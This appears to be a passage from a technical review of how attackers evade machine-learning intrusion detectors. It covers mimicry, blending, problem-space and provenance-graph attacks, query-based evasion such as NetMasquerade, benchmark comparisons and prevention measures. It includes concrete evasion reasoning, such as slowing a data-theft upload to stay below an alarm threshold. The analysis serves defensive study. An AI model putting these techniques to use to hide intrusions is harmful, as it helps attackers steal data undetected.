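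Many studies assume that the attacker knows everything about the detector. They follow Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret. In *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Wagner and Soto (2002) added practical reasons for this assumption. They argued that the code of a popular detector will leak sooner or later. The detector's record of normal behaviour is harder to steal, but most system software behaves much the same on any machine with the same version and settings, so an attacker could approximate the record by studying similar machines. Wagner and Soto did not test how good such an approximation would be.

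This problem is probably worse for network traffic, which varies more from one organisation to another. An attacker can get around it by first taking over a machine that regularly communicates with the target and watching what that machine normally sends. The attacker still can't see the alarm threshold, but can roughly estimate it because operators tolerate only so many false alarms.

Some attackers can also test their attacks on a detector and see the results. Anyone with a copy of a malware scanner can test files on it in private. A network detector sends its alerts to the SOC, where outsiders normally can't read them. For this reason, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, doubt that attacks relying on such feedback are practical against network detectors. Intruders can sometimes get feedback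 anyway, as the CISA red team did by reading its target's security email, but only after breaking in.

Most studies also assume that attackers cannot tamper with the telemetry. *SoK* distinguishes disguising behaviour, which leaves the records accurate, from deleting or falsifying the records. A better model may help detect disguised behaviour, but it can do little about an event that never reached the log unless another record contains some sign of it.

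### Evasion as a constrained problem

As before, let x be an attack and V(x) the set of variants that would still achieve its purpose. The detector turns a variant x′ into a list of numbers φ(x′), its features, and calculates a score s from them. It raises an alarm if the score reaches a threshold τ. The attacker's problem is then to

minimise c(x, x′) over all x′ in V(x), subject to s(φ(x′)) < τ

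where c(x, x′) is the cost of switching from the original attack to the variant. Cost includes lost time, extra work and a greater risk of discovery by other means. If no variant in V(x) scores below τ, the attacker cannot evade this detector with this attack. An attacker who is unsure of the threshold can aim for a score below τ − κ, where κ is a safety margin. Pierazzi and colleagues set the problem up slightly differently and have the attacker look for the variant that the detector classes as harmless with the most confidence.

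Take an invented detector for stolen data with three features, each scaled from 0 to 1:

score = 0.5 × upload rate + 0.3 × timing regularity + 0.2 × destination rarity

The detector raises an alarm at a score of 0.6. The thief's upload has the values 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, so it scores 0.45 + 0.24 + 0.14 = 0.83. The table compares this upload with some variants, assuming that the transfer time depends only on the upload rate.

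| Variant | Upload rate | Timing regularity | Destination rarity | Score | Alarm | Transfer time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.83 | Yes | 1 |
| Slower | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.58 | No | 2.25 times as long |
| Slower and less regular | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.56 | No | 1.5 times as long |
| Very common destination | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.69 | Yes | 1 |

Cutting the upload rate to 0.4 evades the detector but stretches a four-hour transfer to nine hours. Suppose that in any hour there is a 5% chance that something else exposes the thief, such as an administrator looking into a slow server. The chance of discovery during the transfer then rises from 19% to 37%. Nine hours may also be too long for a thief who must finish before the office opens, though a patient thief loses very little from the delay.

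The defender can slow attackers down by lowering the alarm threshold from 0.6 to 0.5. An attacker who changes only the upload rate then has to bring it below 0.24, which makes the transfer take at least 3.75 times as long. But every harmless backup that scores between 0.5 and 0.6 also raises an alarm, and harmless transfers far outnumber thefts.

### Searching with full, partial or no knowledge

An attacker with full knowledge of a detector can calculate how much each feature affects the score. In the invented detector, the attacker can read this from the weights. Lowering the upload rate by 0.1 reduces the score by 0.05, while lowering destination rarity by 0.1 reduces it by only 0.02. For a neural network, the attacker calculates the gradient, which gives the slope of the score with respect to each feature, then makes a small change and repeats the calculation. Decision trees have no useful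 slopes, so the attacker needs other search methods.

An attacker without access to the detector can train a substitute, or surrogate model, on similar data and use it to work out the evasion. This often succeeds because models trained on similar data tend to learn similar patterns. But an inaccurate surrogate can lead the attacker to set off the alarm or to slow the theft more than necessary. If the surrogate has the right threshold but weights of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, it gives the theft a score of 0.57 at an upload rate of 0.5. The thief goes ahead, but the real score is 0.63 and the alarm goes off. If the weights are instead 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the surrogate's score falls below the threshold only at rates under 0.35. A thief who settles on 0.3 escapes detection but takes three times as long as in the original attack, when 2.25 times would have been enough.

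Query-based attacks replace this guesswork with trials. If the detector returns its scores, four trials (one with the original and one after changing each feature) are enough to work out all the weights of the invented detector, though real models need many more. If the detector returns only "alarm" or "no alarm", the attacker has to search for the boundary between the two, and about half of the trials may end in an alarm. These alarms do no harm on a private copy, but on a live network each one could start an investigation.

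Researchers disagree about how much of this happens in real intrusions. elShehaby and Matrawy cite an earlier collaboration between academics and industry that could not identify any real attacker who computes gradients. They consider attacks that need no queries the most practical, but add that random changes to traffic give inconsistent results. Their doubts concern how likely the attacks are, whereas Kerckhoffs' principle is a rule for design. Testing against a fully informed attacker is useful even if no such attacker exists yet, because a detector that passes should also withstand less informed ones. A detector that fails the test may still stop most real intruders.

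### Mimicry on a single machine

Wagner and Soto studied detectors that monitor system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, such as opening a file. One such detector, pH, split a program's activity into overlapping runs of six calls and learned which runs occurred in normal use. It treated unfamiliar runs as suspicious. Earlier researchers had found that attacks usually produced many unfamiliar runs.

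A mimicry attack does its damage in a form that the detector accepts as normal. Let A be the set of all call sequences that raise no alarm and M the set of sequences that achieve the attacker's purpose. Evasion is possible if and only if the two sets overlap:

A ∩ M ≠ ∅

M plays the same role here as V(x) above. It is large because an attacker can insert calls that have no effect between the ones the attack needs. Wagner and Soto found that nearly every system call could be used this way. They described both sets as finite-state machines, which read a sequence one call at a time and either accept or reject it. A standard algorithm can then check whether the sets overlap, which took less than a second in their experiments.

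Wagner and Soto tried the method on an existing attack against a file-transfer server, whose normal behaviour pH had learned from two days of downloads. The first search found no sequence that would carry out the attack and get past pH, because the attack needed three calls that the server never made in normal use. Two of those calls gave the intruder an interactive command line, so Wagner and Soto changed the attack to add an administrator account instead, which is about as harmful. After a few hours of work, they had a sequence made up entirely of runs of calls that pH had learned as normal. Eight of its calls did the damage, and more than a hundred others were padding.

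The first search failed, so pH would have passed a test that required the attacker to reach one particular goal by one particular route. pH failed once the attacker was allowed an equally useful alternative. Anyone who tests a detector has to decide how broadly to define M, and a narrow definition makes the detector look more effective than it is.

pH was also short of information. It recorded which calls a program made but not their arguments, so opening a shared library looked the same as opening the password file. Wagner and Soto advised designers to record arguments and failed calls, and to keep the stock of accepted behaviour as small and precise as possible. Either step shrinks A. But a smaller A also leaves out more of the unusual things that honest programs do, which means more false alarms.

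Wagner and Soto showed that mimicry was a risk, but wrote that it was unclear how serious a threat it would be in practice. They tested one attack on one server program with one detector. They checked the final sequence with a related, stricter program, but never built the modified attack or ran it on a machine protected by pH.

### Blending into network traffic

In 2006, *Polymorphic Blending Attacks*, by Fogla, Sharif and colleagues, applied the idea to network traffic. Attackers were already using polymorphic code, which changes its appearance with every copy so that no signature matches it. An anomaly detector called PAYL could still catch the copies because they did not resemble ordinary traffic. It compared how often each byte value occurred in a packet with its frequency in normal packets. Web requests, for example, consist mostly of readable text, while attack code contains many unprintable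 bytes.

A blending attack also matches the statistics of normal traffic. The attacker estimates them from observed traffic, encodes the attack with byte values that are common there, and adds filler to correct the remaining differences. In the experiments, the estimate stabilised after only 8 to 40 packets, depending on packet length and on whether PAYL counted single bytes or byte pairs.

Fogla and colleagues also measured how many more packets an attacker would need to evade a stricter detector. When the single-byte version of PAYL wrongly flagged one in 10,000 normal packets, an attack using the longest packets could blend in with one packet. When PAYL wrongly flagged one in ten, a thousand times as many, the attack needed three. With short packets the increase was larger, from five packets to 17. Counting pairs of bytes made PAYL only slightly harder to evade, because the threshold then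 had to be much higher to avoid false alarms.

Fogla and Lee (2006), in *Evading Network Anomaly Detection Systems*, proved that finding the best possible blend is NP-complete in general, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. This gives the defender limited protection, because the attacker needs only a blend that scores below the threshold. Fogla and Lee found approximate solutions with standard solvers and a simple step-by-step search. They also intended their framework to help defenders find the weaknesses in a detector that make blending possible.

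PAYL was easy to evade because byte counts don't capture what a request means. Fogla and colleagues noted that detectors that analyse the structure of a message, or look for executable code in it, might still catch a blended attack. This analysis takes more computing power, which is a serious drawback on a fast network.

### Why new features need not give real traffic

Wagner and Soto searched among sequences of system calls, and Fogla and colleagues built actual packets. Much of the later research changed only the numbers that a model receives, which Pierazzi and colleagues call a feature-space attack. A problem-space attack instead changes the real object, such as a program, a file or a stream of traffic. Pierazzi and colleagues counted more than 1,600 papers on attacks against machine learning over six years. Roughly 40 of them dealt with malware, and many of those studied only feature-space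 attacks.

A detector can use φ to calculate features from traffic, but there is generally no way to calculate traffic from a chosen set of features, and some sets correspond to no traffic at all. Suppose a connection summary records 9 gigabytes, 4 hours and an average of 2.25 gigabytes an hour. A feature-space attack might lower the average to 1 without changing the other two numbers. The model may well class the result as harmless, but no real connection could produce it. To lower the average to 1, an attacker stealing the data would have to take nine hours or leave 5 gigabytes behind.

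Ennaji and colleagues point out that evasion methods developed for images do not carry over directly to network features, which are linked. An attacker can change one pixel without affecting the next, but making a single packet longer to change the "maximum packet length" also changes the total and average lengths.

Pierazzi and colleagues set four conditions for a real attack. The examples in the table apply them to the slow upload.

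| Condition | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Available changes | The attacker is able to make the change | The thief can slow the stolen upload but not the company's other traffic |
| Preserved function | The attack still works | All the files arrive intact |
| Plausibility | A person who inspects the result finds it ordinary | An analyst could take the transfer for a backup |
| Robustness to preprocessing | The disguise survives the defender's preparation of the data | Splitting the upload into small connections fails if the defender adds them up first |

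Meeting these conditions usually changes other features too. Pierazzi and colleagues call these changes side-effect features, and they can help or hurt the attacker. Suppose the thief's usual server cuts off very slow transfers, so the thief has to switch to one that the company's machines contact even less often. The upload rate falls to 0.4 as planned, but destination rarity rises from 0.7 to 0.9, so the score is 0.62 instead of 0.58 and the alarm goes off.

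Two theorems relate the two kinds of attack. The first is that a problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists within the real-world limits on the features. The second is that such a feature-space attack guarantees a problem-space attack if the attacker can also make every permitted feature change in a real object. Attackers can often do that with images but rarely with software or traffic.

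Feature-space tests are therefore better at showing that a detector is safe than at showing that it is vulnerable. If an exhaustive search finds no harmful set of features that scores as harmless, no real attack can evade the detector, provided the search covered everything an attacker could do. Finding such a set doesn't prove that the detector can be evaded, because attackers may be unable to produce traffic with those features. Published attacks that change only the features, without producing real traffic, therefore tend to make detectors look more vulnerable than they are.

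Problem-space attacks can be practical. Pierazzi and colleagues added working code from harmless Android apps to malicious ones, without removing anything. They produced thousands of variants automatically, at a few minutes each, and evaded both a well-known malware classifier and a version hardened against such attacks. An earlier attack only added entries to the file where an app declares its permissions, so a defender could find and discard the unused permissions before running the classifier. The new attack avoided this weakness. It was designed for classifiers that inspect an app's code without running it, and the experiments assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of the classifier.

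### Mimicry in provenance graphs

Provenance graphs should make mimicry harder. They record what caused each event, so any harmless-looking activity an intruder adds stays linked to the process the intruder controls. *Sometimes, You Aren't What You Do* (Goyal, Han and colleagues, 2023) examined whether this link protects detectors in practice.

The attacker could only add activity. An intruder can start more processes, read more files and open more connections, but cannot remove events from the log or change what other users do. Every addition had to connect to the attack's own part of the graph, and the original attack had to remain intact.

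The graph preserves the link between the added activity and the break-in, but the detectors discarded that link. A whole graph is too large and too variable to compare with past graphs, so a detector cuts it into small pieces and summarises them in a fixed-length list of numbers. One detector, Unicorn, looked no more than three steps from each node, and another, ProvDetector, used paths of at most ten steps. Added activity that is further than this from the start of the attack produces the same numbers as the genuine activity it imitates.

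The summary then dilutes the attack. If 50 of the 500 pieces in a graph come from the attack, they make up 10% of it. After the intruder adds 49,500 pieces of ordinary-looking activity, the same 50 make up 0.1%. They might look just as strange as before when examined individually, but they hardly affect the overall numbers. ProvDetector avoided this kind of dilution by keeping only the most unusual paths, but other rare, harmless paths could crowd the attack out of the limited places.

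Such camouflage requires a lot of activity for one intruder. Goyal and colleagues added about 80,000 events to one of the DARPA recordings to evade Unicorn. But that was less than 2% of the roughly 4.8 million events in the recording, so a simple limit on volume might not reveal it. Understanding the detector's design also greatly shortened the search. A general-purpose program that learned by trial and error which connections to add ran for seven days against the simplest detector without success, while the tailored method produced an evading graph in about two seconds.

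Most of these experiments edited recorded graphs, so they do not show whether an intruder could produce the same graph on a working machine. Goyal and colleagues therefore staged a live attack against three detectors trained on a user visiting two websites. One version of the attacker could read the system's logs. The other knew only that a browser was running, and imitated ordinary use by visiting other popular sites. Neither version raised an alarm, although ProvDetector ranked some of the second attacker's visits among the most unusual activity. This is good evidence that the attacker did not need to reproduce an exact set of features. But ordinary use is much easier to imitate on a machine whose user visits two websites than on one in a busy office.

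In *Evading Provenance-Based ML Detectors with Adversarial System Actions*, published the same year, Mukherjee, Wiedemeier and colleagues also varied what the attacker knows. They mainly considered attackers without inside knowledge of the detector, but also tested blind and fully informed ones.

Newer detectors try to keep more of the context that the older summaries lost. *ProvAgent* (2026) describes a detector that learns how each kind of program normally behaves, so padding that doesn't suit a program makes that program look more suspicious. *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (2026) combines several views of the graph and judges small parts of it instead of the whole. Both papers report that their detectors held up well against the 2023 attack. But that attack was designed for the weaknesses of older systems, and an adaptive attacker would study the new ones first. In *A Context is Worth a Thousand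 Lies*, Nasr, Rastogi and Tabiban found that detectors that use context resist crude padding better, but that an attack adapted to them can still mislead them.

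## How well intrusion detectors withstand evasion

Experiments on evasion range from editing a table of connection summaries to attacking a running machine. Editing a table is by far the easiest method and lets researchers test many detectors on millions of records, but it provides the weakest evidence of what an intruder could do.

### Tests that change only the features

Many of these tests use the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) describes as a standard baseline. It changes a record x in one step:

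x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

J measures the model's error on the record, and the gradient ∇ₓJ gives the slope of that error for each feature. FGSM uses only the sign of each slope, so every feature moves up or down by the same amount, ε. Against the previous section's hypothetical data-theft detector, FGSM would lower all three features by ε, and the score would fall by ε(0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2) = ε. The original theft scored 0.83 and the alarm threshold was 0.6, so the thief would need an ε just above 0.23. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recalculates the slopes after each one and keeps every feature within ε of its original value.

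In *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026) applied both methods to ACI-IoT-2023, a set of 1.23 million connection summaries from a network of smart devices. They tested a random forest, an LSTM (a neural network designed for sequences) and a six-layer network that they call convolutional, although its layers are fully connected. The simulated attacker knew everything about the two neural networks. A random forest has no gradient, so they tested it on the records they had altered to fool the six-layer network. An ε of 0.01 shifts each feature by a hundredth of its standard deviation. The table shows accuracy.

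| Detector | Unaltered | FGSM, ε = 0.01 | FGSM, ε = 0.1 | PGD, ε = 0.01 | PGD, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-layer network | 99.1% | 95.5% | 49.5% | 85.4% | 28.7% |
| LSTM | 99.4% | 85.0% | 51.3% | 68.6% | 29.6% |
| Random forest | 99.98% | 26.8% | 26.6% | 26.9% | 28.0% |

The forest was the best detector on unaltered records but the worst after the smallest change. Raj and colleagues attribute this to the fixed thresholds in decision trees. A tiny change can move a feature across a threshold and send the record down another branch, whereas a neural network's output changes more smoothly. They also found large differences between types of attack, with F1 falling by up to 78% for reconnaissance, such as scans for open ports, but by only 0.04% for brute-force password guessing. They link this to how tightly the records of each type cluster. But they measured clustering by the average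 distance between records of the same type, which does not show how far those records are from the boundary with harmless traffic.

The results are weak evidence about real intrusions. Raj and colleagues altered the harmless test records as well as the attacks, but a real attacker can't control everyone else's traffic. The neural networks' performance fell most on this harmless traffic. The 30 features in the data include each connection's time and identifier, which can reveal the label in a staged recording. A forest that had learned when each attack took place could fail after a slight shift in the timestamps, so its collapse may partly reflect a reliance on timing. Raj and colleagues also concede that their alterations would produce broken packets.

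*A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) uses a cleaner design, altering only the attacks. It moves each attack in a straight line towards μ, the average harmless record: x′ = (1 − ε)x + εμ. At ε = 1, all attacks have the same values for every feature the test can change. A detector relying only on those features could not tell a port scan from a theft, but a real attacker could not make both look like the average connection and still carry them out. The paper acknowledges that some of its altered records may be impossible to produce.

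*Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026) is the broadest of the recent feature-space tests. Alatawi used eight methods to alter attack records until they fooled one neural network, then gave the same records to 15 detectors, including that network. This imitates an attacker who has trained a surrogate model on very good data. The detectors' average detection rate fell from 87% to 67%. The 67% covers about 231,000 unaltered and 205,000 altered attacks, so the detectors caught only about 45% of the altered ones. That agrees with the average evasion rate of 56% in the paper's main text, but not with the 41% in its abstract.

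Alatawi's results do not support a general preference for neural networks over trees. The random forest's detection rate fell by 32 percentage points, and that of the neural network used to make the alterations fell by 35. LightGBM, which also combines decision trees, had the lowest evasion rate and still caught 87% of the mixture. Evasion rates also depended on the attack method. The median across detectors was between 82% and 88% for FGSM, PGD and DeepFool, while two other methods rarely worked on any detector except the one they were designed to fool.

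### Tests that alter packets

*Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2020) was among the first papers to combine adversarial machine learning with changes to real traffic, without assuming full knowledge of the detector. The attacker can alter only traffic from machines it controls and never sees the detector's output. The method first uses a surrogate model to find a set of features close to the boundary between harmless and malicious traffic. It then searches for changes to the packets, such as delays and extra packets, that bring the real features as close as possible to that target. The search is necessary because there is no way to calculate traffic directly from features.

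The evasion method's main target was Kitsune, an anomaly detector made of small neural networks that learn to reproduce ordinary traffic and raise an alarm when they reproduce traffic poorly. In half the cases tested, more than 97% of the altered traffic evaded Kitsune. The method suits attacks that depend on volume or repetition, such as floods, scans and password guessing, because the detectors it targets don't inspect packet contents.

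Five years later, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems*, presented NetMasquerade, an attack that needs no knowledge of the detector's features. It works against detectors that block suspicious traffic, because an outsider can often tell whether a packet got through by waiting for a reply. The attacker first trains a model on more than a million ordinary connections from a public collection, so it learns which packet sizes and delays usually occur together. A second program learns by trial and error which packets of an attack to change, and the first model fills in ordinary-looking values. To test a disguise, the attacker sends a probe with the same sizes and delays but no malicious content. A reply means the disguise worked.

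Liu and colleagues replayed 12 recorded attacks against six detectors and compared NetMasquerade with other methods, including the one by Han and colleagues. The table shows the lowest and highest averages among the detectors.

| Method | What the attacker needs | Attacks undetected |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes to timing | Nothing | 11–22% |
| Random timing plus extra packets | Nothing | 39–53% |
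| Han and colleagues, features unknown (five detectors) | A guess at the features | 27–58% |
| Han and colleagues, features known (Kitsune) | The list of features | About 80% |
| NetMasquerade | Blocked-or-not feedback | 92–99% |

Han and colleagues' method depended heavily on knowing the features. Without that knowledge, it did no better overall than random timing changes combined with extra packets. NetMasquerade changed at most ten packets per connection and usually needed between 1,000 and 2,000 probes to reach its full success rate. Against one detector, it reached 36% of its final success rate after 200 probes and 89% after 1,000. Liu and colleagues argue that this volume of probes is too low to set off the scanning alarms in common products. NetMasquerade's success rate fell by only about six percentage points when 5% of the feedback was wrong.

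These are the strongest published results against network detectors discussed here, but they apply only under certain conditions. All six detectors judged traffic by packet sizes, timing and similar statistics, without reading the contents. The attacker also needs a detector that blocks traffic, and many only send alerts to a SOC. The researchers sent real packets but replayed recorded attacks, so nobody broke into a machine with the disguised traffic. They confirmed that two kinds of flood kept almost the same sending rate, which is good evidence that those would still work. The evidence for other attacks is more indirect. For example, small delays and padding should seldom stop a password-guessing program, but proving this would require running one.

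*PLAA* (2026) describes another program that alters one packet at a time. This one is explicitly penalised for changes that damage the attack. It pads headers and contents and tries to keep the original traffic rate.

### Industrial systems and host records

Unlike office traffic, much industrial network traffic describes physical equipment, so an attacker's false readings must be consistent with one another. If an attacker makes a tank appear full, for example, the reported flow into it and the state of its valves must match. *FEVA-ICS* (2026) presents a benchmark for testing detectors in such systems. Its main attack, CorrShift, changes related readings together so that they remain physically plausible and consistent over time, and uses the detector's outputs to choose the next change. In the experiments, CorrShift consistently outperformed attacks prepared on a surrogate model. An intruder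 would need a way to alter the readings and some view of the detector's decisions, which would be difficult for an outsider to get.

*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi, 2026) describes an attack that requires no queries. It exploits how detectors often group packets into time windows before calculating features. For example, a detector might count commands in ten-second windows and flag any window with six or more. An attacker sends six commands between second 10 and second 20, the last at 19.7. Delaying that one by 0.4 seconds moves it into the next window, so the detector counts only five and raises no alarm, although the equipment still receives the same commands in the same order.

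The attack shifts a packet just far enough to cross the nearest window boundary, provided the shift is within the normal variation of the attacker's own traffic. The attacker must guess the window length, but common tools use only a few default lengths. Ennaji and colleagues tested the attack on two industrial data sets and three kinds of classifier. It reduced detection when a connection contained enough packets to redistribute and had almost no effect otherwise. An attack that could query the detector succeeded more often but needed many queries for each window.

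Most of the evidence on detectors that use host records still comes from the 2023 experiments on provenance graphs. The live attack by Goyal and colleagues remains the most realistic of these. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that attackers could evade provenance detectors by choosing their actions carefully. New detectors have since done well against the 2023 camouflage, but the teams presenting them ran the tests, so the results still need independent confirmation.

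### Why the success rates cannot be compared

The 56% from Alatawi and the 97% from Liu and colleagues measure different things, so comparing them does not show which detector is better. Let D be the share of attacks that a detector catches before alteration and D′ the share it catches afterwards. Researchers may report the fall, D − D′, the share of attacks that goes undetected, 1 − D′, or the share of previously detected attacks that now escape. The third measure equals (D − D′) / D if alteration never exposes an attack that the detector had missed before. For a detector that goes from 40% to 30%, the three results are 10 percentage points, 70% and 25%. Liu and colleagues use the second measure, which also counts attacks that the detector would have missed without alteration.

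Accuracy can be even more misleading. In one experiment by elShehaby and Matrawy, FGSM reduced a neural network's accuracy from 99.7% to 84.2%, but the network still caught 99.5% of attacks. Nearly all the lost accuracy came from false alarms on harmless records, which the researchers had also altered. Such an attack might overwhelm a SOC with alerts but would not hide an intruder.

Tests also lack a common scale for the amount of change they permit. Alatawi rescaled each feature so that its smallest value became 0 and its largest became 1, which means the size of a 0.1 change depends on the most extreme records. elShehaby and Matrawy found a packet-length feature in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 for which four records out of millions had values near 6,000, while nearly all the others were below 1,500. A change of 0.1 is about 600 bytes with those four records and about 150 without them. Neither size can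 be converted into NetMasquerade's limit of ten changes per connection.

Liu and colleagues set each detector to the alarm threshold with the best F1 on their validation data, whereas a SOC would choose one according to how many alerts its analysts can handle. An evasion rate therefore means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

Several results also depend on data with known faults. elShehaby and Matrawy used CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and acknowledge its errors in labels and features. Alatawi used a dataset that merges several older laboratory collections, including that one. The merged dataset's creators rebuilt the connection summaries from the original packets, which avoids CICFlowMeter's mistakes but doesn't make the staged attacks more varied. A detector that relies on a shortcut may look too weak if one small change removes its only clue, or too strong if the test doesn't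 allow the attacker to change that clue. Readers can't tell which error applies without knowing what the detector relied on.

### Is evasion impractical?

elShehaby and Matrawy's draft of March 2026 goes further than these objections and argues that evasion attacks on network detectors remain impractical. They start from the fact that an outsider has no access to the list of features inside a detector. This is correct, and it rules out a direct copy of what Raj and colleagues or Alatawi did. It does not affect attacks that change packets.

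According to elShehaby and Matrawy, an attacker who changes packets needs to know which features the detector uses and how it prepares them. Many studies that claim to assume no knowledge give the attacker this information anyway. Han and colleagues defended assuming that the attacker knows the features on the grounds that designers often publish them. When Liu and colleagues retested that method with the features unknown, it did much worse, which supports elShehaby and Matrawy's argument in that case. But NetMasquerade succeeded without the feature list, so only some attacks need it.

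NetMasquerade needed feedback instead, and elShehaby and Matrawy doubt that outsiders can get it. They add that an intruder with enough access to read a detector's output could use trial and error, without advanced mathematics. Their doubt is reasonable for a detector that only sends alerts to analysts, but if a detector drops packets, an attacker can notice the missing replies without any access to it. The timing attack on industrial detectors also avoids the problem, although it works only on some traffic.

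The altered attack must also still work. If an attacker changes a length field or a flag incorrectly, the destination discards the packet. Changing the text of a database injection will probably make it useless. The attacker does not directly control the target's replies, so features such as the number of bytes returned are hard to change. Many features are also linked, which restricts the attacker further. In their best-supported objection, elShehaby and Matrawy cite an earlier survey that found no thorough evaluation of whether altered traffic remained malicious. Newer packet-level attacks address this by using only delays, padding and extra packets, but evidence from complete, working intrusions is still missing.

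Their last premise is that deployed models keep changing, so what an attacker learns soon goes out of date. They tested this on three kinds of detector, retrained daily. With up-to-date gradients, FGSM made a simple linear classifier miss every attack and reduced an ordinary neural network's detection rate from 100% to 51%. After one day's retraining, changes calculated from the old gradients had no effect on the linear classifier, and the neural network caught 88% of attacks. The retraining data contained no altered attacks, so the change in the model was enough to make the old gradients much less effective.

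The experiment assumes that preparing an attack takes at least a day. NetMasquerade's model of ordinary traffic took about 75 hours to train, but that stage does not involve the target. Learning to evade a particular detector usually took about an hour, well within a daily retraining cycle. CSE-CIC-IDS2018 also contains different attacks on different days, so a day's retraining probably changed the detectors more than it would on a stable network. elShehaby and Matrawy also point out that retraining should make little difference to an attacker who makes blind changes and does not use gradients.

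They examine three evasion methods that could work in practice. One, by Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi (2024), adds between 1 and 100 random bytes to packets. It needs no knowledge of the detector, but it can make an attack easier to detect. Another, by Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025), infers how a detector is reacting from signs such as response times and processor use. These signs also vary with network load, and watching them for long periods gives defenders more time to notice the intruder. In the third, Debicha and colleagues (2023) trained surrogate models on traffic that infected machines could supposedly capture, but the experiment gave the attacker half of the target's training data.

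The argument is persuasive for a detector that only raises alerts, uses unpublished features and faces an outsider, but much less so for one that blocks traffic at the edge of a network and judges it only by size and timing. elShehaby and Matrawy also worry that unrealistic attacks lead to expensive, unnecessary defences. It is sensible to decide which attacker a product has to withstand before spending money on hardening it, but this concern does not justify skipping testing.

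### What attackers do to deployed products

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, a 2022 position paper by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, found no real attacker computing gradients. According to elShehaby and Matrawy, it argued that attackers use simple methods that work. The finding is not evidence that learned detectors are hard to evade, because an attacker has no reason to do anything more difficult if a simple change is enough.

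In 2019, researchers at Skylight Cyber found that the malware detector made by the security company Cylance was strongly biased towards files with features of a particular video game. They added text from the game to malicious programs without changing what the programs did, and the detector rated most of them as harmless. The same text worked on many different programs, so an attacker could have used it without understanding the model.

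The case involved malware files, not network intrusion, so it provides only limited evidence about the detectors in this section. An attacker can usually add unused text to a file without affecting the program, but padding a network connection may slow the attack or change how the other computer responds. Still, the case shows that a commercial detector can rely on a shortcut that ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal.

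Field reports from 2026 describe evasion but do not measure it. The CISA red team that modified BloodHound was avoiding signatures, which requires no knowledge of a learned model. Security companies publish figures on how fast intruders move, which can help a SOC plan its response but do not measure evasion. That would require the share of known intrusions that a learned detector saw and classed as harmless, counted separately from those that left no trace in the telemetry or that analysts ignored. Even a careful figure would probably be too low, because it would omit intrusions that nobody discovered.

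### Prevention instead of better detection

A defender who can't be sure that a detector will recognise a disguised attack can try to make the attack fail anyway. Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, makes a related argument in *Machine Speed is a lie* (MalwareTech, 2026). He sees AI as continuing a long trend towards faster attacks, which established measures can prevent without AI. He rejects security vendors' claims that AI lets attackers move at "machine speed" and that only AI can stop them. In 2003, the number of machines infected by the SQL Slammer worm was already doubling every 8.5 seconds. Language models are slow compared with ordinary malicious code, and most criminals prefer to buy a service that already works.

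flyingpenguin's *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster*, a reply on another security blog, lists the measures that Hutchins recommends. They include Credential Guard, which protects login secrets stored in Windows, and LAPS, which gives every Windows machine its own local administrator password. Others are dividing a network into segments, changing credentials regularly and isolating machines automatically. If the thief in the running example steals the laptop's local administrator password, LAPS prevents its use on any other machine. It makes no difference whether a detector would have classed the login attempt as harmless.

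Most of these measures do not depend on recognising an attack, so disguising the traffic does not defeat them. Automatic isolation is an exception, because an attacker who evades its trigger also avoids the isolation. Prevention cannot stop every intrusion, so detection is still needed. In the running example, the employee needs access to the file server, so neither segmentation nor a unique administrator password would stop an attacker who had stolen the employee's own password.

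flyingpenguin's reply accepts Hutchins's recommendations but disputes the evidence for them. Hutchins uses figures from the security company CrowdStrike for how quickly intruders move beyond the first machine (29 minutes on average, 27 seconds at the fastest), but dismisses a figure on attackers' use of AI from the same press release. Hutchins's claim that most attackers have not adopted AI is based on years of private access to criminal operations, which readers cannot check. The reply also cites a case that Hutchins left out. In June 2026 the research group OALABS published the session logs of an amateur who had used commercial AI models to break into at least 14 companies.

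The OALABS case weakens Hutchins's claim about who uses AI, but not the argument for prevention. A novice with an older model got into 14 companies, so many of them may well have lacked basic protection. The reply doesn't describe the companies' detectors or report whether any raised an alarm, so the case provides no evidence on whether AI helps intruders evade detection.

Microsoft takes a position between the two. It argues that stolen credentials spread quickly and that a company under attack doesn't have time to restore trust in its login systems. According to Microsoft's own description, its Defender product therefore tries to predict where an intruder will go next and tightens protection there in advance. Companies would not need to keep the strictest settings in force everywhere, but they would again depend on detection, because an intruder whom Defender doesn't notice would face only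 the ordinary settings.

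## How detectors age and how retraining can be poisoned

Most of the evasion experiments tested an attacker against a detector that didn't change. A detector in daily use loses accuracy even if nobody tries to evade it, because networks and attacks keep changing after its training data end. Researchers call this change drift, and the usual remedy is to retrain the detector on recent telemetry. But attackers produce some of that telemetry, and they can use it to make the next version of the detector worse, which is called poisoning.

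### Three causes of decline

Ordinary activity changes when a company installs a new backup program or its staff switch to another video-call service. A detector trained before the change then raises more false alarms. *SEROA* (2026) shows this kind of drift without any attackers. It tested three models that identify which online service a stream of encrypted traffic belongs to. They did well when the training and test records were from the same period, but their average F1 fell to roughly 75% when the test records were from a later period.

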